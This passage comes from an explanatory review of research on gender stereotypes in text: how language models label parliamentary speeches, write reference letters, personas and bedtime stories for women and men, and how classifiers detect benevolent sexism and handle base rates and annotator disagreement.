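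The model found sexism in 886 of these speeches. It labelled 706 as benevolent and 392 as hostile, with 212 given both labels. Opponents of women's rights often combined the two, as when one MP argued in 1872 that the qualities that made women a comfort at home also made them unfit for politics. Supporters' sexism was mostly benevolent. In 1867, for example, Sir George Bowyer supported letting women vote, but wanted them to do so by paper because he thought it indecorous for them to attend the hustings.

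To check the model's labels, two researchers labeled 300 of the speeches themselves and settled their disagreements by discussion. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with their final labels was 0.71 for whether a speaker supported women's rights, but only 0.46 for benevolent sexism. Before their discussion, the researchers' agreement with each other on benevolent sexism was even lower, at 0.27. When the model flagged sexism, it was right 77% to 86% of the time (its precision), but it found only 43% to 46% of the true cases (its recall).

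The model therefore missed more than half of the sexism that the readers found, and the true totals are probably higher. The contrast between the two sides appears in the human labels too:

| | Speeches for women's rights | Speeches against |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist, according to the model | 21% | 54% |
| Sexist, according to the human readers | 38% | 77% |
| Share of sexist speeches that were only benevolent, according to the model | 81% | 19% |
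| Share of sexist speeches that were only benevolent, according to the human readers | 92% | 9% |

The human figures for opponents come from only 30 speeches. Some labels are debatable. In 1992 Ian Paisley welcomed a female Speaker and said that "a woman has a tenderness that some males do not have". The model labelled this benevolent sexism, which its instructions defined as praise that serves to justify restricting women's roles. Paisley's remark stereotyped women, but he made it while welcoming one into a powerful job.

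Hostile sexism fell from 60% of the sexist speeches in 1870–1899 to between 27% and 30% after 1929, while benevolent sexism stayed between 74% and 83%. (The two add up to more than 100% because some speeches contained both.) Khursheed and colleagues suggest that open hostility became unacceptable in Parliament sooner than paternalism did. Hostility could also have declined because fewer MPs were arguing against women's rights. Opponents were responsible for most of the hostility, and their share of the speeches fell from 35% in 1870–1899 to 6% after 1950. Separating the two explanations would require tracking hostility among opponents alone.

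Khursheed and colleagues also ran a sentiment analysis program on the sexist speeches. It rated 87% of the hostile speeches and 77% of the benevolent ones as negative. Benevolent sexism in a political argument may not sound kind, so a search for pleasant language would miss much of it. However, the program was trained on film reviews and may rate Victorian speeches inaccurately.

### What the counts leave out

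Word counts ignore context in large collections of text, just as they do in reference letters. A simple count would treat "she isn't especially warm" as praise for a woman's warmth. Software that analyses grammar can catch some of these errors, but it can't detect sarcasm.

The methods also misclassify some people and leave others out. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers and found that most treat everyone as either male or female. Programs often infer a person's gender from a name, which is unreliable for names like Andrea, usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. A non-binary person whose colleagues write "they" may be assigned the wrong gender or left out of the data. Adding "they" to the word lists wouldn't solve this, because "they" usually refers to several people.

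Stańczak and Augenstein also warn that researchers who assume gender matters may not question a result that fits a familiar stereotype. One safeguard is to control for a candidate's field, as in the research on economists' letters.

Finally, an association isn't necessarily a harm. Hoyle and colleagues give the example of "pregnant", which writers apply almost only to women because it is almost always women who get pregnant. Stańczak and Augenstein distinguish between harm caused by how a group is portrayed and harm in which its members lose jobs or other resources. An odds ratio of 2.43 for "warm" could be evidence of a stereotyped portrayal, but it can't show that any of the women lost a job because of that portrayal.

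## What do language models write about women and men?

Researchers who study letters about real people can never be certain that the women and men were equally kind or able. With a language model, they can describe the same imaginary person twice and change only the gender. If the replies differ consistently, the person's record can't explain the difference.

### One student, two names

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, gave ChatGPT a counterfactual pair of prompts. One asked for a reference letter for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other asked for one for Joseph, a male student of the same age at the same university. ChatGPT described Kelly as "a pleasure to work with" and a "well-liked member" of the academic community, and Joseph as a "natural leader" and a "role model". The prompts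 contained nothing about leadership or popularity, so the model added both.

One pair proves little, because a model's output is partly random and might call Kelly a leader the next time. So researchers send each prompt many times, or fill a template with many names, ages and jobs. They discard refusals and failed answers, count the communal and agentic words in the rest, and adjust for text length. Then they compare the totals for women and men and check whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

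Changing only the gender in a prompt is hard because names like "Kelly" and "Joseph" may also suggest different ages or religions, so researchers either use many names or avoid names altogether. They can also vary the style of a prompt instead of the person in it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that workplace prompts with features associated with women's speech, such as hedges and adjectives like "lovely", got shorter and less formal replies.

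### Reference letters in 2023

Wan and colleagues first had ChatGPT write 120 letters from prompts that gave only a name, gender, age and occupation. They compared the letters using nine word lists. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that words from the list were more common in letters for men.

| Word list | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
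| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

Most of the differences match the stereotype, but several of the ratios are close to 1, and the researchers treated this small test as preliminary. For the main test, they swapped names and gendered words in Wikipedia biographies so that a man and a woman could have the same career. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters from these biographies, and Alpaca, a smaller model from Stanford University, wrote 4,228. Classifiers then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, formal or informal, and positive or negative.

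Both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences for men. If half of the letters were for women, the differences were about 0.27 standard deviations for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca, which is too small to notice in a single letter but could matter across thousands. The test statistics were very large (10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca) partly because such statistics grow with the number of letters. ChatGPT's letters for men were also slightly more positive, by about 0.15 standard deviations, so its letters differed in valence as well as content.

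The individual words didn't all fit the stereotypes. The adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women included "warm", "emotional" and "stunning", but those most typical of its letters for men included "kind", "humble" and "generous".

Wan and colleagues also analyzed the sentences that the biography didn't support. In letters for women, these invented sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole, and the researchers took this as a sign that invention makes the bias worse. For men, they tested only whether invented sentences were more agentic, and the result (p = 1.00) strongly suggests that they were less agentic too. So invented sentences may just be vaguer in letters for both women and men.

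### "Delicate" women and "muscular" men

Word lists can find only the stereotypes that their makers thought of. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) avoided this problem by taking the words from text that language models wrote. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The models wrote 2,700 self-descriptions, or personas, covering women, men and non-binary people from five ethnic groups.

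Cheng and colleagues based their method on the idea of a marked form, like "lady doctor". They treated "man" and "White" as the unmarked defaults and looked for words that set other groups apart from them. They scored each word with the log-odds method from *Fightin' Words*, which stops rare words from dominating the list. To count as typical of Asian women, as "petite" did, a word had to be significantly more common in personas of Asian women than in personas of White people, and also significantly more common than in personas of men.

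The words that distinguished women in general included "beautiful", "delicate", "petite", "grace" and "modest". Those for men included "muscular", "broad", "tall", "beard" and "sports". A sentiment program rated none of the distinguishing words for any group as negative. GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93 on the program's scale from −1 to 1. A search for unpleasant language would therefore have found almost nothing.

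Some of the words contradicted a stereotype. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, and "resilient" appeared mainly in personas of women of colour, especially Black women. Cheng and colleagues use Grice's rule of relevance to argue that if a writer mentions independence only when describing women, readers may conclude that it is unusual in a woman. They also cite work linking the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress, because people may not help a woman they expect to cope.

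These prompts encourage stereotypes because they give the model nothing to describe except a group. A human writer given the same instructions might also mention a beard. The researchers found similar patterns in stories, where a model could have written about anything, but they generated only 30 for each group.

### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and more recent test, asking 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt specified the storyteller (such as a father or an aunt), the family's country of origin and the child's gender. With 12 storytellers, 35 countries and five attempts at each combination, they planned 67,200 stories and kept 62,873.

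| Type of word | Daughters' stories, per 1,000 words | Sons' stories, per 1,000 words | Adjusted difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communal | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |

A 150-word story for a son would contain, on average, about 0.4 more agentic words and 0.5 fewer communal words than one for a daughter. No parent could notice that difference in a single story, but the overall differences went in the same direction for every storyteller and every country. Daughters' stories mainly had more words for friendliness, while words for good moral character were slightly more common in sons' stories. Career words were about twice as common in sons' stories, but the whole collection contained only 320 of them.

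The bias also appeared in newer models. Muthukumarana and colleagues calculated the ratio of agentic to communal words, which was 16% higher in sons' stories across the models. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest they tested, at about 49%. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2024, showed no clear difference. Developers have since released stronger models, which the study did not test.

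To check the word counts, three people read 50 pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair put more emphasis on warmth, initiative and other qualities. They agreed with each other fairly well. Their judgements of warmth correlated with the counts of communal words (0.67), but the correlation between their judgements of initiative and the counts of agentic words was weak and uncertain (0.25). The counts therefore support the claim that daughters get warmer stories more strongly than the claim that sons get more adventurous heroes. The counts also cover every character, not just the hero, and the hero of a story for a girl may be a boy or an animal.

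Other recent evidence is more mixed. *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), an op-ed in the South African newspaper *Daily Maverick*, describes the results of giving 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. The stories mostly gave men plans and ambitions, and women emotions, relationships and caring roles. This agrees with the results for bedtime stories, although the test was far smaller.

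*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined résumés that models wrote in German and found no broad difference between women and men in agentic or communal words. The reason may be the language or the kind of text, since a résumé mostly lists jobs and qualifications, while a reference or a story leaves more room for praise. The bedtime stories don't show whether language makes a difference, because they were all in English, whichever country the prompt named.

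### Equally warm, but more about warmth

Two descriptions can be equally positive but praise different qualities, as in the manager's letters, which describe a woman as "lovely and supportive" and a man as "brilliant and driven."

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, distinguished two properties of descriptions of groups. Direction is whether a description portrays a group as high or low in a quality such as warmth. Representativeness is how much of the description concerns that quality. They cite earlier research in which Americans rated nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent. But when people listed traits freely, they mostly used words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors.

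Nicolas and Caliskan asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to list the characteristics that American culture associates with many different groups. Across these groups, how warm or cold a group sounded explained only about 5% of the variation in how much of its description was about warmth. The equivalent figure for competence was 6%. Women and men sounded about equally warm, but warmth took up significantly more of the description of women (p = 0.010). The difference in how warm they sounded only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), so it may be real. The pattern is clearer for Christians and Hindus, who sounded almost equally warm even though warmth took up much more of the description of Christians.

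Associations like these may also affect how models judge job applicants. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated women lower for jobs advertised in agentic language than for jobs advertised in communal language (6.72 versus 7.53 out of 10), while men's ratings hardly changed.

### Why safety training may leave compliments alone

A model first learns from a huge collection of text that includes many insults. Developers then train it further to behave well, often by having people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The model becomes more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. If a rater sees one answer that calls women weak and another that calls them nurturing, she will probably choose the second. Her choice teaches the model to avoid the insult but doesn't discourage the flattering stereotype.

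The instructions to raters may contribute to these stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues found that the closest criterion to stereotyping in a rating guide published by OpenAI was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". Calling a woman delicate doesn't obviously denigrate anyone. But the guide was written for different models from the ones they tested, so they drew no firm conclusion about the cause.

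The best evidence comes from putting the same question to people and to models. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three models how society sees seven groups. On a five-point scale, people's average ratings of warmth and competence ranged from about 2 to 4, while the models' stayed between 3 and 4. People, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all put women highest on warmth and men highest on competence. Gemini 1.5 followed the human pattern less closely. People and models also supplied their own words for each group, and these were the most frequent:

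| Group | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | emotional, caring, weak, nurturing, insecure | compassionate, empathetic, nurturing, emotional, multitasking |
| Men | strong, leader, confident, aggressive, leaders | competent, assertive, traditional, conservative, confident |
| Bisexual people | confused, kind, insecure, promiscuous, indecisive | fluid, diverse, inclusive, open-minded, misunderstood |
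| Non-binary people | confused, weird, brave, lost, weak | inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive |

The model's words for women include "nurturing" and "emotional" but not "weak" or "insecure", as one would expect if training had removed insults and left the rest of the stereotype. But the question was about society's views, so "nurturing" was arguably a correct answer. Ostrow and Lopez therefore also had the models write descriptions and stories. GPT-3.5's most distinctive words included "kindness" and "compassion" for women and "courage" for men. This part of the study is weaker because it used only 50 texts per group and the models are now old. Stories about non-binary and bisexual people often focused on rejection and hardship, so even a sympathetic portrayal could reduce them to their difficulties.

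Direct questions about prejudice may miss such associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models showed little bias on such questions but a good deal on a word-sorting task. In a version about gender, a model might assign each word in a list of family and career words to women or men. The score is the share of family words it gives to women, plus the share of career words it gives to men, minus 1. A model that gave 90% of the family words to women and 80% of the career words to men would score 0.7, while one that ignored the stereotype would score about 0.

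Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, point out a similar problem in models that describe pictures. Human feedback has made these models' answers so positive that sentiment measures often miss stereotypes.

All this fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly. To do that, researchers would have to give the same prompts to one model before and after its safety training, and count insults and flattering stereotypes separately. Without that comparison, the pleasant tone could also come from the text the model first learned from, since much of what people publish about women is polite.

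### Do models only mirror what people write?

Models learned these patterns from people, so their letters and stories may be no more biased than what people write. The similar rankings in Ostrow and Lopez's survey give this idea some support. Researchers could test it by having people and models do the same writing task.

Cheng and colleagues compared Black and White personas written by language models with ones that people had written from the same prompt, and counted words from lists of racial stereotypes. The models used more of these words than people did, but only pleasant ones such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. The count was rough because GPT-3.5 also called White men tall and athletic, so its White personas contained even more of the "Black" stereotype words than its Black personas. The count also doesn't show whether models stereotype women more than people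 do.

Language models and people can be compared directly on gender, though the comparison concerns who appears in a story and not how the writer praises them. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which a talking animal announces that it must go somewhere. The models produced 23,800 stories about seven animals in four settings, and the researchers recorded the pronouns for each animal. In an earlier survey by the online magazine *The Pudding*, 1,327 people continued almost the same story, always set at a river.

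| | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Models, river | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| Models, all settings | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |

Finkley and colleagues report that models were about one-sixth as likely as people to write a female animal across all four settings, and closer to one-fifth as likely in the river stories alone. In the river stories, the models also wrote fewer male animals than people did, but they wrote almost no female ones. People wrote three males for every female, while the models wrote 11. The people were readers of one magazine and may not be typical, but published books are also less imbalanced than the models' stories. Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent'*, cites an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals were about twice as common as female ones.

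Models can therefore exaggerate a pattern in human writing. One possible reason is that later training narrows what a model writes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes evidence that such training can make portrayals of a group more alike. If most writers call a woman kind but some call her ruthless or funny, a model that sticks to the most common description will portray women more uniformly than the writers did.

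It isn't yet known whether language models praise women in more stereotyped ways than people do. Muthukumarana and colleagues had no bedtime stories by human parents for comparison, and acknowledge that they can't show whether the models made the stereotypes stronger. Wan and colleagues didn't ask professors to write letters from the same biographies as the models. Either comparison would test this better than another count of what models write.

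### Can developers correct it?

The easiest correction is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "avoid gender stereotypes". Wan and colleagues suggested adding such rules, but later work by Wan and Kai-Wei Chang, cited in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), measured the balance of agentic and communal language and found these instructions unreliable. Letting a model reason before it answers may also help, since the research on word-sorting tasks reports that reasoning "selectively reduces" the bias there.

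A more thorough approach is to train the model on better examples. In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) first examined HH-RLHF, a public dataset that developers use for safety training. Of its 3,154 examples about gender bias, 293 had a biased answer marked as the better one, so a model trained on them would learn some bias from training meant to reduce it.

They then made a new dataset of about 8,000 questions, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. Many of the questions invite a biased reply, for example by asking if it isn't normal for women to do the cooking. GPT-3.5, instructed to be neutral, wrote the chosen answers, and a model without safety training wrote the rejected ones. Human checkers judged 99.7% of the chosen answers to be free of gender bias. The researchers trained two sizes of Llama 2 to prefer the chosen answers, and report that these models gave less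 biased answers than versions trained on HH-RLHF or given no such training.

It is less clear how much this would help with compliments. Only about half of the rejected answers were biased and the others were worse in quality, so the models may partly have learned to write better answers. The 836 test questions also came from the same dataset as the training questions. A model can learn to disagree that women belong in the kitchen and still call Kelly a pleasure to work with, because a request to write about Kelly isn't a question about women. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, subtitled "Preference Learning Fails, Supervision Succeeds", is also less favorable to this kind of training. Supervision here means training a model to copy examples of the text that developers want.

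Editing a model's internal numbers is another possibility. In a small Llama model, Muthukumarana and colleagues could identify the child's gender from these numbers more than 99% of the time. But when they replaced the numbers at one point in the model with those from the prompt for the opposite gender, the stories changed no more than they did after random edits. Finding gender in a model is much easier than removing its effects, as is also the case with word embeddings.

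Any correction also needs a sensible goal. Cheng and colleagues argue that adding opposite stereotypes, such as calling women "independent", can make independence seem exceptional. It can also leave most of the description about warmth, so Nicolas and Caliskan want developers to measure how much of a description concerns a trait, as well as whether it portrays someone as high or low on that trait. Avoiding gender altogether can cause a different problem. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encouraged neutral language to prevent bias, and that female animals disappeared as a result. Developers haven't confirmed this, and the six models varied widely. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4o. Finkley and colleagues would prefer models to spread female, male and other characters more evenly.

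Warmth could disappear in the same way. A developer who wants equal bedtime stories could reduce the communal words in daughters' stories to the level of sons', or remove most of them from everyone's stories. Either change would pass a test that measured only the difference between girls and boys. But children would get colder stories, and a good nurse might get a reference that left out her kindness. It would be better to give sons more stories about friendship and daughters more about solving problems. Developers therefore need to measure how much warmth and agency each group gets, as well as the gap between them.

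## Can software recognise a benevolently sexist sentence?

Counting words across thousands of stories can show that a model writes more about warmth for girls, but it doesn't identify the sentences a developer should change. To find those sentences, researchers train classifiers, programs that assign a text to a category such as "sexist" or "not sexist". Websites already use classifiers to find abuse, but most look for rude or hostile language. "You're so smart, for a girl" contains nothing rude, so an ordinary filter will probably let it through.

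### Compliments on Twitter

Jha and Mamidi (2017), in *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, set out to build a classifier for benevolently sexist remarks and knew of no earlier attempt. They searched Twitter for phrases and hashtags they associated with benevolent sexism, including "smart for a girl", "like a man", "love of a woman" and #womensday. From the 95,292 tweets they collected, they picked out 7,205 that expressed one of the benevolent beliefs in Glick and Fiske's theory, such as the belief that women need men's protection. Most of these were retweets, which left 712 different tweets. Three other people checked the 712, and their agreement was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

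For comparison, Jha and Mamidi took 2,254 hostile tweets and 7,129 harmless ones from an earlier hate speech collection by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy. They first ran a sentiment program that adds up scores for the positive and negative phrases in each tweet.

| Tweets | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Hostile | 3% | 10% | 86% |
| Other | 7% | 77% | 16% |

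A filter for negative language would catch most of the hostile tweets and almost none of the benevolent ones. But the researchers counted a tweet as benevolent only if its tone was positive, so the 83% partly follows from their definition. In the parliamentary speeches that Khursheed and colleagues studied, by contrast, a sentiment program rated most of the benevolent sexism as negative.

Jha and Mamidi then trained three kinds of classifier to sort the tweets into benevolent, hostile and other. They measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found):

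F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best classifier scored 0.87 overall. Because each tweet had exactly one label, this means it labelled 87% of them correctly. Labelling every tweet "other" would have scored about 0.71. For benevolent tweets, the researchers report scores only for the two weaker classifiers, 0.80 and 0.73. The one that scored 0.80 looked at individual words and ignored their order. It was right 97% of the time when it labelled a tweet benevolent, but it found only 69% of the benevolent tweets.

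### What had the classifiers learned?

These scores are hard to interpret because the benevolent tweets were collected through a different search from the others. The hostile tweets often mention *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking programme, and a woman on it called Kat. A classifier could do well just by learning that "like a man" and "#womensday" go with benevolent tweets and "Kat" with hostile ones. It might then flag "Happy #womensday to the team that fixed the server" and miss "Leave the budget to us, you've got enough on your mind." Jha and Mamidi acknowledge that their search terms biased the collection and probably missed many forms of benevolent sexism.

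In *Call me sexist, but* (2021), Samory, Sen and colleagues tested a simple rule that labelled a tweet sexist if it contained any gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress". On Jha and Mamidi's data, the rule had an average F1 of 73% across sexist and non-sexist tweets, although it would also flag a harmless sentence like "My mother lives in Leeds." Toxicity scores from Perspective, a tool that websites use to moderate comments, performed worst on every collection of tweets. Perspective rated sexist tweets from the benevolent collection as less toxic than tweets that were rude but not sexist.

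Samory and colleagues then paid people to make sexist sentences non-sexist with as few changes as possible. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". A simple classifier trained on the older tweets scored about 90% on similar tweets, but less than 70% when these edited sentences replaced the harmless tweets in the test. Guessing would have scored about 50%. Including some edited sentences in the training data made the classifiers more reliable, presumably because the word "women" alone was no longer enough to predict that a sentence was sexist.

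The hardest test used 764 statements from psychologists' questionnaires, including the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. The best classifier trained on a mixture of sources scored only 63% on these, and a classifier trained on the questionnaire statements reached 72%. Psychologists write such statements in a neutral tone, so they contain few of the cues to sexism that a program learns from angry tweets.

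Samory and colleagues also had five crowdworkers relabel each of 678 tweets from the benevolent collection. A majority called only 183 of them sexist. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the new instructions also defined sexism differently. They had categories for stereotypes, rules of behaviour, and the defence or denial of inequality, but none for adoration. Jha and Mamidi's example "What is man without the love of a woman!" doesn't clearly fit any of them.

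The crowdworkers may also have been slow to recognise friendly remarks as sexist, as people were in Barreto and Ellemers's research. The crowdworkers disagreed with the psychologists on only 21 questionnaire statements, but most of those expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men. The new labels are therefore not clearly better than the old ones.

### A category for backhanded compliments

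A longer list of suspicious words wouldn't help, because the words in a phrase like "smart for a girl" are harmless individually, and a list that caught it would also catch many other sentences. In *Gender Bias in Text*, Doughman and Khreich (2022) sort biased language into types and choose a detection method for each. They supply word lists for terms like "chairman", but for benevolent sexism they recommend training a classifier on labelled examples. However, the examples they published are mostly about pronouns, as in "A nurse should ensure that she gets adequate rest," so anyone who wants to detect benevolent sexism has to find examples elsewhere.

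Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, collected 20,000 comments for a competition between research teams. The comments came from Reddit and from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They divided the sexist comments into 11 types, including "backhanded gendered compliments", which seem to praise women but belittle them or imply that they are inferior. Their example is "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished".

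Only 91 of the 4,854 sexist comments were compliments of this type. The share in ordinary life may differ, because the Reddit comments came from forums where the researchers expected sexism, and many were collected because they contained insults or had high toxicity scores. Some flattering stereotypes, such as "Women are naturally better at caring," may also have gone into the category for supposedly natural differences between the sexes.

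The best team scored 0.87 at separating sexist from harmless comments, but the best score for naming the type of sexism was 0.56. Both scores average the F1 of every category, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Together, the ten best systems recognised 33% of the backhanded compliments. They mistook 20% for derogatory descriptions of women and 17% for claims about natural differences. These percentages are rough because the test included only 18 such compliments. Naming the type was also easier than it would be in practice, because every comment in that part of the competition was sexist.

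Kirk and colleagues read 100 comments that the ten best systems had all got wrong when deciding whether a comment was sexist. In 24 cases, the human label was wrong. In most of the others, the systems had missed real sexism, including seemingly positive remarks such as "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!"

Some of the false alarms were comments against sexism. One was a complaint that women always have to entertain men to avoid being attacked. People who object to a sexist remark often repeat it, as in "My boss told me I was smart for a girl, and I'm furious." A program that reacts to the phrase will flag the complaint along with the original remark. If a website deletes whatever the program flags, it will delete complaints from some of the women it meant to protect.

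### Newer classifiers

Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, improved on the competition's results by adding training examples. They had GPT-4o write three new versions of every example in the five rarest types, using a prompt that defined the type. This added 192 backhanded compliments to the original 64. Three classifiers then voted on each comment. They scored 0.60 for naming the type, compared with 0.52 without the extra examples.

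Khan and colleagues used a language model to generate explanations of comments that a classifier had got wrong. For "Thank you for all the women who are still sensible", the explanation was that the thanks imply that many women aren't sensible, which is the kind of implication an ordinary filter misses. Training on such explanations raised the score to 0.88 on the simpler task of deciding whether a comment is sexist. But the researchers prompted the model to explain how a comment might relate to a particular category, which is easier than noticing the problem among thousands of ordinary comments.

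Khan and colleagues also found that the classifier was more than 90% confident in most of its mistakes. Systems that recheck only low-confidence cases would miss these mistakes. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025), for example, describes a system that uses a classifier's confidence to decide which posts need debate. Its test data include 10,034 posts in English and Spanish from the 2025 round of EXIST, a yearly competition to detect sexism on social media.

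Researchers can also ask a general language model to label sentences without training a special classifier. In the study of Parliament, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a speech as sexist but found fewer than half of the sexist speeches. Some of those speeches were long political arguments, so the result may not apply to a one-line compliment. Developers have also released stronger models since.

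### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good classifier can be wrong most of the time when it flags something rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 sentences from its staff appraisals, and 200 of them are benevolently sexist. Its classifier finds 80% of the sexist sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 160 sexist sentences and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so only about 25% of its 650 flags are right.

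The same classifier would look much better on a test with more sexist sentences:

| Sexist sentences in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 2,400 | 1,920 | 380 | 83% |
| 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 20 | 16 | 499 | 3% |

Samory and colleagues used equal numbers of sexist and harmless sentences, as in the first row. In Kirk and colleagues' data, 24% of the comments were sexist, as in the second row, because the researchers had deliberately looked for sexist comments. They mention estimates that abuse of every kind may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of what people post. Benevolent sexism could be more common than that in staff appraisals, but the company can't assume that its classifier will do as well there as in a published test.

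Whether 25% is good enough depends on how the flagged sentences are used. If someone in the personnel department reads all 650, she will find 160 sexist ones, compared with about 13 in 650 sentences chosen at random, so the classifier saves her a great deal of work. But if the program automatically warns the author of every flagged sentence, three out of four warnings will be mistaken, and managers will soon ignore them. For 80% of the flagged sentences to be sexist, without the classifier missing any more sexist sentences than it does now, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.4% of the harmless sentences instead of 5%.

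The number of flags also exaggerates how common the problem is. The classifier flags 6.5% of the sentences, but only 2% are sexist. The company can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

The correction works only if the company knows the false alarm rate precisely. It would estimate that 3.3% of the sentences were sexist if it believed the rate was 4%, but 0.7% if it believed the rate was 6%.

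Comparing appraisals of women and men is harder still. A classifier that has learned to react to words like "she" and "girl" may wrongly flag more appraisals of women, and the company could then blame its managers for a bias in the software. One precaution is to swap the gender in harmless sentences and check whether the classifier's output changes.

### When readers disagree

These calculations assume that somebody knows which sentences are sexist. Three trained annotators, all women, labelled each comment in Kirk and colleagues' data. Khan and colleagues report that all three agreed on none of the 91 backhanded compliments. Two agreed on 19, and each annotator chose a different label for the other 72. By comparison, all three agreed on 29% of the comments that used gendered insults casually.

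An expert made the final decision when all three differed. A classifier's score on backhanded compliments therefore depends largely on how well it predicts the opinions of a few experts.

Some disagreement is error, and training can reduce it. Kirk and colleagues gave 200 comments to untrained crowdworkers, whose majority vote labelled 96% of the harmless comments as sexist. The majority vote of trained annotators matched the researchers' own answers for 96% of all the comments.

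Other disagreements come from missing context. "You'd be perfect on reception" could be sincere praise for someone applying to be a receptionist and an insult to someone applying to be a lawyer. The annotators saw each comment without the conversation around it, so they had to guess. Showing them the conversation would settle some of these cases.

But people can also agree on what a remark means and disagree about whether it is sexist. As Gul suggested, ordinary people and academics often mean different things by the word. Political attitudes also matter. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), Aiqi Jiang and colleagues found that people who were more inclined to deny discrimination against women were less likely to label texts as sexist, while those who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to.

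One approach is to choose a definition of sexism and train all annotators to apply it. Kirk and colleagues did this, recruiting only women because women are the main targets of sexism. The method suits a website that has to enforce a single rule, which users can at least read and dispute. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that any classifier trained on their data will reflect their values and those of annotators living in Britain.

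Another response is to keep everyone's answers. Since 2023, EXIST's organisers have had six people label each tweet, a woman and a man from each of three age groups. They also score systems on how well they predict the split in those labels. If four of the six people call a tweet sexist, a system that gives it a 67% chance of being sexist scores better than one that gives it 0% or 100%.

A percentage still may not show whether opinion split by gender. If the three women call a remark sexist and the three men don't, the result is 50%, just as it could be if each group were divided. In the first case, the women may have noticed something the men missed. With only six people, a gender split on one tweet could easily be chance, but the same split across hundreds of tweets would be worth reporting separately.

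Researchers could also ask narrower questions than whether a sentence is sexist. Two people who disagree about whether "women are delicate flowers" is sexist might still agree that it is about women in general, sounds admiring and implies weakness. A website could then decide which of these features matter, and people who disagreed with the decision would know what it was based on.

### Ranking sentences instead of labelling them

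People who disagree about which sentences count as sexist may still agree about which of two sentences is worse. Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of Bias*, used this idea to give 1,000 sentences written by GPT-3.5 a graded score for gender bias. They gave the model ordinary sentences to complete or rewrite. For instance, it continued "The country discovered new land" with praise for "the brave men who explored it". Natural examples were hard to get. One early attempt produced the explanation that an item came in bubble wrap "because the woman had delicate hands".

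Twenty people at Microsoft Research India, 12 men and eight women, then compared the sentences in groups of four, picking the most and the least negatively biased sentence in each group. These two choices determine five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the two middle sentences unknown. Each sentence appeared in eight different groups, and two or three people judged each group.

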